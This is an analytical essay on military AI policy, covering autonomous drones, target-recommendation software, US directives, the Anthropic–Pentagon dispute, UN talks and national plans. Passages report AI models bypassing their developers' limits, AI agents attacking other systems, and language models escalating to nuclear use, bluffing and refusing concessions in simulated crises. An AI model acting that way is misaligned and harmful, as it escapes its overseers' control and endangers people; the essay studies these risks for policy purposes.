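Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but people fly most of these drones by remote control. In the best-established use of autonomy there, a pilot picks a target through the drone's camera, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link.

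Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attacker needs 1.3 drones per hit on average instead of 6.7. Most definitions wouldn't count these drones as autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target.

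The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is thinner. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself. Both claims may be true, but neither source is neutral, since Saker was selling drones and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

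A UN panel similarly reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters the year before with weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone that could attack without a data link. The panel didn't establish that any drone had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said a human operator had to choose it. Wreckage can show what software a drone carried, but usually not whether the software was in use.

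In Gaza, the main controversy is about software that recommends targets. Israeli officers told +972 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person the Lavender system had marked, mostly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 people on the reported list in 26 eight-hour days, compared with about nine years at half an hour each. The Israeli military says its analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

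Suppose software makes 1,000 target recommendations and 100 are wrong. An officer who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes misses 20, and one who catches 10 per cent misses 90. In both cases, the records will show that a person approved every target.

The United States has since used AI-powered systems in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Diplomats have raised similar concerns about Sudan. But as Anews notes, public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular attack, and none of these reports confirms that a machine chose whom to kill.

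### Would machines make better decisions?

The strongest military arguments for autonomy are speed and resistance to jamming. A ship that waits for human approval before firing may sink, and a drone that needs a radio link is useless where the enemy can jam the link. Autonomous weapons can also replace soldiers in dangerous positions. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American defence leaders think the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

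Machines might also make fewer mistakes, because they don't get tired or frightened. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending.

Trusting an automated weapon system can be deadly. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen. Patriot software had misclassified the British jet as a missile, and the crew had very little time to question the classification.

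Even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes per attack, they could kill more people by mistake. Suppose human operators attack the wrong target 4 per cent of the time and machines do so 2 per cent of the time. If cheap machines lead a government to carry out 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of mistakes rises from four to six. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may also be more willing to start a war.

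The laws of war are difficult to automate. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Software may learn to recognise a tank, but whether destroying it justifies killing three civilians nearby depends on how much the tank matters to the battle, and an image of the tank doesn't show that.

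It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible. A court can try a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, but if an autonomous weapon kills a civilian because of a flaw in its training, the programmer didn't choose the target and the commander may have followed every rule. A government can hold the commander responsible anyway, but that is fair only if the commander could have foreseen what the weapon would do.

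The behaviour of autonomous weapons is hardest to foresee when two sides' machines react to each other, because neither side can test its software against the other's in peacetime. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 1,000 points in the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Prices soon recovered, and stock exchanges tightened their rules for halting trading. Nobody could halt a similar chain of reactions between two armies' weapons, and the deaths it caused couldn't be reversed.

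### The American rule

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It doesn't ban them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, though many people believe the directive requires it.

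Designers must let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler, an analyst who advises Congress, explaining that this doesn't require manual control. A person could study the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself. The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to cover both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts for hours, but it gives a court or an inspector very little to measure.

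The directive works mainly by requiring senior officials' approval. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the forces use it. Some weapons are exempt, including cyber weapons and certain defences for ships and bases. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

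Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. Congress has therefore demanded more information, as Basumallik and colleagues describe.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must tell Congress |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | Any change to the directive, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any with waivers, every year to the end of 2029 |
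| Fiscal year 2026 | Each waiver, within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They want Congress to require one, so that a temporary exception can't become permanent unnoticed.

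In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, but by late November the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

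Critics also dispute what the directive should cover. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the last revision an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. More recently, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would address a gap in the directive, because a missile doesn't count as autonomous if an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a target picked by software, even though the software made most of the decision.

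Congress may settle some of this in the defence act for fiscal year 2027. A House draft would require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. The Senate's draft is more detailed but doesn't directly address waivers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether an AI company could set its own limits on how its model was used. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude model for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The dates that follow come from a court's account, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

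| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that using Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how to fight within the law, and that it can't depend on a tool whose maker may have trained it to refuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The company also says the government punished it for its views on AI safety.

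American policy permits autonomous weapons, so a contract for "any lawful use" could allow them. The most specific remaining limit would be Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes and can waive. Still, Anthropic's prohibition doesn't obviously cover software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, and language models seem much better suited to that work than to steering a drone.

Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, with opposite results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the designations. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion in the other case. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains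 that the law in that case concerns the risk from an "adversary".

The law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the appeals court there ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law treated a contractor's open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk.

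Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

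A company's refusal may not change much if its competitors accept the terms. Okaz reports that seven other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, have agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for secret work, including choosing targets. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), Trump's June memorandum orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A ministry that wants lasting limits on autonomous weapons will therefore need them in law, because a supplier's terms end with its contract.

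### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members act by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Ukraine, which has a strong military interest in autonomous drones, was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

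The conference gave government experts two more years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, since 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

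Some observers and former military officials now say countries should be ready to negotiate elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, so a defence ministry shouldn't assume the treaty will restrain its most likely enemy in a war.

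### Asking an AI what to do in a crisis

An AI adviser can influence a leader's decision to start or widen a war, even though it doesn't fire weapons itself. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, partly because they can't run such experiments in real ones.

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run eight imaginary countries for fourteen turns. All five showed some tendency to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and nuclear attacks occurred, though rarely. Another team found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and that the details of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Companies have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

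*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear superpower. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from thirty actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

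The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of violence.

| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons, or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times through the game's accidents |

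The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model (with a model's games against itself counted twice), so Gemini's 7 per cent is a single game. The models' reluctance to concede is better supported. Eight of the thirty actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed. He has published his code, so other researchers could test this by running every scenario both with and without a deadline.

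The main objection is that a model playing a leader in a game may behave very differently from a model advising a real one. In the tournament, the models made the decisions themselves and every game had a winner, which may have encouraged them to treat the crisis as a contest. Language models are also trained on many thrillers, which may have influenced how they played. A model advising a real leader would answer questions from officials who had other sources of information and would face the consequences. The models also played only one another, so the tournament can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

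These are good reasons not to use the percentages as forecasts, but the experiments still show that a planner can't assume an AI adviser will be cautious. A ministry that wants to use one could test it by describing the same crisis many times, changing only the deadline or wording. If the advice switches between negotiation and attack, leaders shouldn't rely on it when they have ten minutes to decide.

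### Who can launch nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Russia had made no similar public commitment by then. According to most accounts, even the Soviet Dead Hand system left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

A promise to keep a person in control of the launch does not limit how much that person relies on AI to interpret the warning. Suppose an AI warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks. If a real attack occurs once in ten million checks, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. A president who hears only that the system is "99.999 per cent accurate" could easily believe that almost every alarm is real.

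Stanislav Petrov judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 to be false partly because it showed only five missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve many more. An officer today could make a similar judgement only if they had information that AI hadn't filtered and time to use it. Governments that promise human control should therefore protect independent sources of warning and keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack, which give leaders more time to decide.

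### From automatic weapons to automatic wars

Simple autonomy is the least speculative way in which AI could upset defence plans. Automatic guns already defend ships, and software already steers drones to their targets. Combining such weapons with programs that recognise vehicles requires no breakthrough. Planners can reasonably expect many armed forces to have the combined systems well before a programme funded in 2029 delivers anything.

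The idea that AI will direct whole campaigns and decide when to escalate is much more speculative. Governments would have to give up authority that political leaders usually guard closely, and the systems would have to cope with deception and political aims that change during the war. The evidence for this strategic autonomy comes mostly from simulations.

A government might partly hand over decisions to use lethal force to software without intending to. In the hypothetical border plan, suppose the neighbour's drones stray across the border at night and the defender's guns shoot them down automatically. The neighbour's software then locates the guns and recommends striking them, and an officer approves within seconds. The defender's software recommends striking the launchers. People approve each strike, but the two countries could be at war before either government has met.

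Planners can reduce this danger by limiting where autonomous weapons operate and for how long, and by making sure someone can switch them off. They can also require a minister's approval for any strike across the border, although this would slow the response to a real invasion.

A ministry can test whether its officers' approval is more than a formality by secretly adding false targets to an exercise. If the officers approve 45 of 50 false targets, they are catching only 10 per cent. The ministry should then slow the flow of recommendations until the officers catch most of the false targets, and plan on its forces being able to attack fewer targets.

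## What governments have planned so far

Officials seldom say which view of AI's future they hold, but their budgets, deadlines and unfilled posts give some indication. For each plan, readers can check whether the government has questioned any of the assumptions behind its existing defence plans, identified developments that would make it change course, and backed the plan with money or authority.

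Using today's AI is also different from preparing for transformative AI, and a navy could do the first very well without ever doing the second. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the US Navy has asked for ideas on using AI to lay out the systems inside its next attack submarine. That is a use of today's AI, whereas planning for transformative AI would include asking whether a rival's AI could find the submarine in the 2060s.

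### The committee that Congress asked for

Section 1535 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2026 is the clearest official attempt to plan for AGI. It requires the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to co-chair it. Other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, the officials in charge of weapons purchases, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

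The law, which AGORA reproduces, gives the committee six duties. It must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and study the technologies that might lead to them. It must assess how adversaries could use AI, including any attempt to reach AGI, and develop defences against such uses. It must analyse how advanced AI would affect American commanders. Finally, it must produce a strategy for adopting such AI, with ways for people to override it and an estimate of the money and staff required.

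These duties cover at least two planning assumptions: that people decide when to kill and that warning comes early enough. The committee must also look at AI "across multiple time horizons", which is close to the hedging view. But Congress didn't ask the committee to choose signposts and gave it no budget of its own.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists five sections under the act's heading for AI. Only Section 1535 is mainly about AI that doesn't exist yet. The other four deal with electricity for datacentres, a ban on AI from China and several other countries, a team to assess AI models, and isolated computer systems for experiments.

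The act doesn't define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, which is AI that can match or exceed people at any task. A committee using this definition could truthfully report that AGI was decades away even if a much narrower system was already revealing the locations of submarines.

It is unclear whether the committee exists. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement six days after the deadline without saying whether the Pentagon had met it, and no meeting appears to have been publicly reported since. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the Pentagon may have formed the committee quietly. But the deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, which should give outsiders better evidence.

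The committee also has little time to influence spending. Officials start each budget more than two years ahead, so the first one the report could shape from the beginning is for fiscal year 2030. Section 1535 expires at the end of 2027, 21 months before that fiscal year starts. Unless Congress extends the section, nobody on the committee will have a duty to check what the Pentagon did with the committee's advice.

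### Adopting AI at wartime speed

US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, on 9 January 2026. In it, he orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and starts seven projects. He wanted the first demonstrations within six months.

| Project | Purpose | Planning assumption it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find new ways to fight with AI and against it | People decide when to kill |
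| Agent Network | Use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning to attack | People decide when to kill |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of war with AI | Potentially any of them |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years" | Warning comes early enough |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Possibly nuclear deterrence, though the strategy doesn't explain |
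| GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to leading AI models | None directly |
| Enterprise Agents | Use AI agents for office work | None directly |

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law. The department will measure how quickly each project deploys AI and how much people use it, and will base future funding mainly on such measurements.

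The deputy secretary could learn from these measurements how fast the Pentagon was adopting AI, but not whether China had begun to track American submarines, so they aren't signposts. The strategy never mentions AGI. Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", and his response is to adopt the current models faster than anyone else.

Faster adoption has some value as a hedge. Hegseth requires new AI systems to have replaceable parts that other companies can supply, which makes a wrong choice cheaper to correct, although the rule doesn't help with hardware such as a submarine's hull. If the Pentagon can update its software in 30 days, it also needs less warning of a new cyber threat.

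The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to about three million people in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Two months later, it said 1.1 million had used it. That is fast uptake for a large bureaucracy, but it doesn't show how often people used it or whether their work improved. If funding depends on use, commanders will also have a reason to tell their staff to log in.

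The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included its first dedicated line for autonomy and AI, of $13.4 billion. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reports that most of it was for uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels, and their software. Only $200 million, or 1.5 per cent, was specifically for AI and automation. The article also describes a wave of departures from the Pentagon's AI office in 2025.

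Oversight has had even less support. In 2022 the Pentagon made one office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026, a month after Hegseth told the department to speed up, the office had filled three of its ten posts, according to a GAO audit described by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. It may have hired more people since.

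The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy, published in January 2026, has four priorities: defending the American homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more, and expanding the arms industry. None of them is about AI. In public at least, the department treats AI as a better way to pursue its existing aims, and hasn't said that AI might require different ones.

### The White House's orders

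In June 2026 President Trump issued an order and a memorandum on AI and security. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier" models. Developers can voluntarily submit these models for government review before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees both documents as a turn towards caution, partly because AI models had been bypassing the limits their developers set.

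Others read the memorandum almost the opposite way. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

The memorandum gives each side some support. The White House tells agencies to test their AI and make sure people can control it. But it also tells them to provide the most advanced models "without delay", and some of the restrictions Klare mentions are meant to stop companies from limiting military use, as Anthropic had tried to do. The memorandum is mostly about adoption, though it puts more emphasis on testing than Hegseth's strategy does.

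A few of the memorandum's measures would help with planning for transformative AI, even though it never mentions AGI. Intelligence agencies must give priority to studying foreign AI, and the government is to create a reserve of outside experts. Agencies must also review their policies every year. If the length of task that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between reviews, so a yearly review is a poor substitute for signposts. The memorandum also proposes a range for testing AI on national security tasks, but only if Congress provides the money.

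The memorandum promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Trump may mean only that American forces should have better AI than anyone else's. But a decisive, lasting lead could frighten a rival into a preventive attack, and Chinese officials can't be sure how much he means. Patell and Guest's advice about demonstrating restraint suggests different wording.

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*) gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one and asks officials to propose a better definition by 28 November. Until the definition changes, "super intelligence" in an American document may refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that summarises emails, and planners will need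 another term for AI that greatly surpasses people.

The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Existing programmes "will continue uninterrupted under the new banner", according to the department's release, quoted by The Vanguard USA. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) also reports that the mission is unchanged. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes an $821 million contract from July for work on the office's data platform, and reports that the office still answers to the under secretary for research and engineering. The new name is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon has begun to prepare for superintelligence.

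On the same day as the September order, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises technical controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls are meant to cover biological and chemical threats and stop models from breaking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single method of testing and appoints no common auditor. The auditors report to the companies' boards, but a defence ministry would also want to see their findings, especially if it ran the same models.

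Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders also include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official to whom the renamed office reports. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority the role would have, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

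### Speed and caution

Officials who want to move fast argue mainly that rivals won't wait. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, said that a US slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from advancing and that there is "no magical kill switch", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Troy Meink, the air force secretary, told Politico that AI is a race the United States can't lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*.

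A better argument from Hegseth is that armed forces learn by using a technology. A military that waited for perfect AI would have nobody who knew how to use it. He wants units to try AI tools, report problems within days and get improved versions quickly. His argument fits Horowitz's research on aircraft carriers, in which the navies that practised most gained the most.

Critics reply that the Pentagon can also lose control of its AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Politico that a runaway AI which breaks into websites and damages systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. He said the department can be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one. Horowitz, quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, wants the government to be able to evaluate the models itself, partly because AI companies profit from advertising what their models can do. Kupor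 partly agrees, saying the government won't simply wait for companies to report on their own checks.

The strongest version of Hegseth's position is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This depends on what the AI does. Suppose two months of testing would deprive the forces of 2 units of benefit, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw that only testing would catch. If the AI drafts supply orders and the flaw would do 5 units of harm, skipping the tests would do 0.5 units of harm on average. That is less than the benefit lost by testing, so the Pentagon should deploy the AI at once. But if the AI recommends targets and the flaw would do 100 units of harm, the average rises to 10 units, and the Pentagon should wait.

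The strategy doesn't distinguish between these cases. The Pentagon's separate reviews for autonomous weapons are required by department policy, not by law, and Hegseth doesn't say whether his new board may waive them.

### Britain, Canada and NATO

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 also concentrates on adopting AI. The government accepted all 62 recommendations. It plans to spend £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" that will connect sensors to weapons by 2027, and to set aside at least a tenth of its equipment budget for novel technologies. It also intends to build up to twelve new attack submarines, which will enter service from the late 2030s.

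A ministry can sensibly buy both, but the submarines depend on remaining hard to find at sea, and the review doesn't appear to name any event that would make the government reconsider them. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a 2024 RAND Europe study for the British defence ministry, James Black and his colleagues questioned more of these assumptions. They looked beyond the battlefield at how AI might help small groups do more harm and make crises more likely to escalate. The study is advisory, so the ministry doesn't have to act on it.

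The same is true of the Canadian workshop that urged governments to prepare for AGI within five years. It considered more extreme futures than Britain's review did, but it had no authority to order equipment or move troops.

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, and in 2025 its members agreed to bring new technology into service within 24 months. It took only about six months to buy a version of Maven, the American software that combines sensor data and helps officers pick targets. But NATO's four-year planning cycle is now longer than the time it allows for buying the technology. A submarine's last twenty years of service also fall mostly beyond the nineteen years that NATO's planning targets focus on.

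### China's plans and the talks with Washington

Chinese military writers describe three stages of modernisation. Armed forces first acquire machines such as tanks and aircraft, then connect them with information networks, and finally use AI throughout, which the writers call "intelligentised" warfare. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". In 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces. China aims to largely modernise its armed forces by 2035 and have a "world-class" military by mid-century.

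This timetable fits the gradual view, in which AI is the next stage of a process that began long ago. But *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania's 2017 study of Chinese military writing, found that some strategists expected a more abrupt change. They thought combat would become too fast for people to keep up, so commanders would have to leave many decisions to machines. These strategists questioned the assumption that people decide when to kill. Their articles aren't official plans, however, and China doesn't publish what it spends on military AI.

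The United States and China have started to discuss some of these dangers. Axios reported that after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters.

An incident channel would meet a need that emerged in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where players who blamed a rogue AI wanted to work with China immediately. But a government can report an accident only after it discovers that its own AI is responsible. After OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, the company took nine days to discover that they were responsible. The two governments would also need to agree on how quickly each will search its records after the other reports an attack, and on what evidence it will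 share.

### Comparing the plans

The plans are much more specific about adopting AI than about noticing when an assumption has failed.

| Plan | Assumptions it questions | Signposts | Money or authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | People decide when to kill; warning comes early enough | None in the law, though the committee could choose some | Very senior members, no budget of its own, expires at the end of 2027 |
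| Pentagon AI strategy | Mainly that existing ways of fighting and buying are fast enough | None in the public text; it measures adoption | Funding, monthly reports and a board that can waive rules |
| June memorandum | Mainly that AI supplies are secure and reliable | None; yearly reviews instead | Firm deadlines, but spending depends on Congress |
| September accord | That serious cyber attacks need human experts, by implication | None | Voluntary |
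| British defence review | That crewed forces can fight without much more AI | None apparent | Money for AI and for submarines |
| NATO's plans | That slow purchasing is acceptable | A review every four years | Members' own budgets |
| China's published plans | That people can keep pace with combat, in some military writing | Target dates for its own forces | Unpublished |

Most of these governments are acting on a version of the gradual view, in which the country that adopts AI best will gain the most. American officials often describe the competition as a race with a decisive prize, as the discontinuity view does, but they have put most of the money they disclose into drones, data and access to current models. These purchases would be useful in nearly any future, so they aren't evidence of how likely officials think an abrupt change is. Governments have done the least to act on the hedging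 view, and the best example is a committee that may not have met.

### What secrecy hides

Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex with further projects. Trump's memorandum required another classified annex by 3 September, and the steering committee's report may have one too. The Pentagon could already have a list of signposts for submarine detection, with an officer responsible for each. It would have good reason to keep the list secret, because a rival that knew the signposts could try to avoid triggering them.

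Outsiders therefore can't conclude that a government has no plan just because it hasn't published one. They can still see some of what a serious plan would require, such as new laws, filled posts and changes to large orders for ships. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. Jim Mitre, who helped to set up the Pentagon's AI office before he joined RAND, said in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that the US government was "not well prepared" for AGI. Warner had doubts about the new force's authority, and as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee he sees many documents that the public doesn't.

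Congress could ask whether the steering committee exists, how often it has met, how many signposts it has adopted, and whether each signpost has an official and a budget assigned to it. The Pentagon could answer all of these questions in public without revealing what the signposts are.
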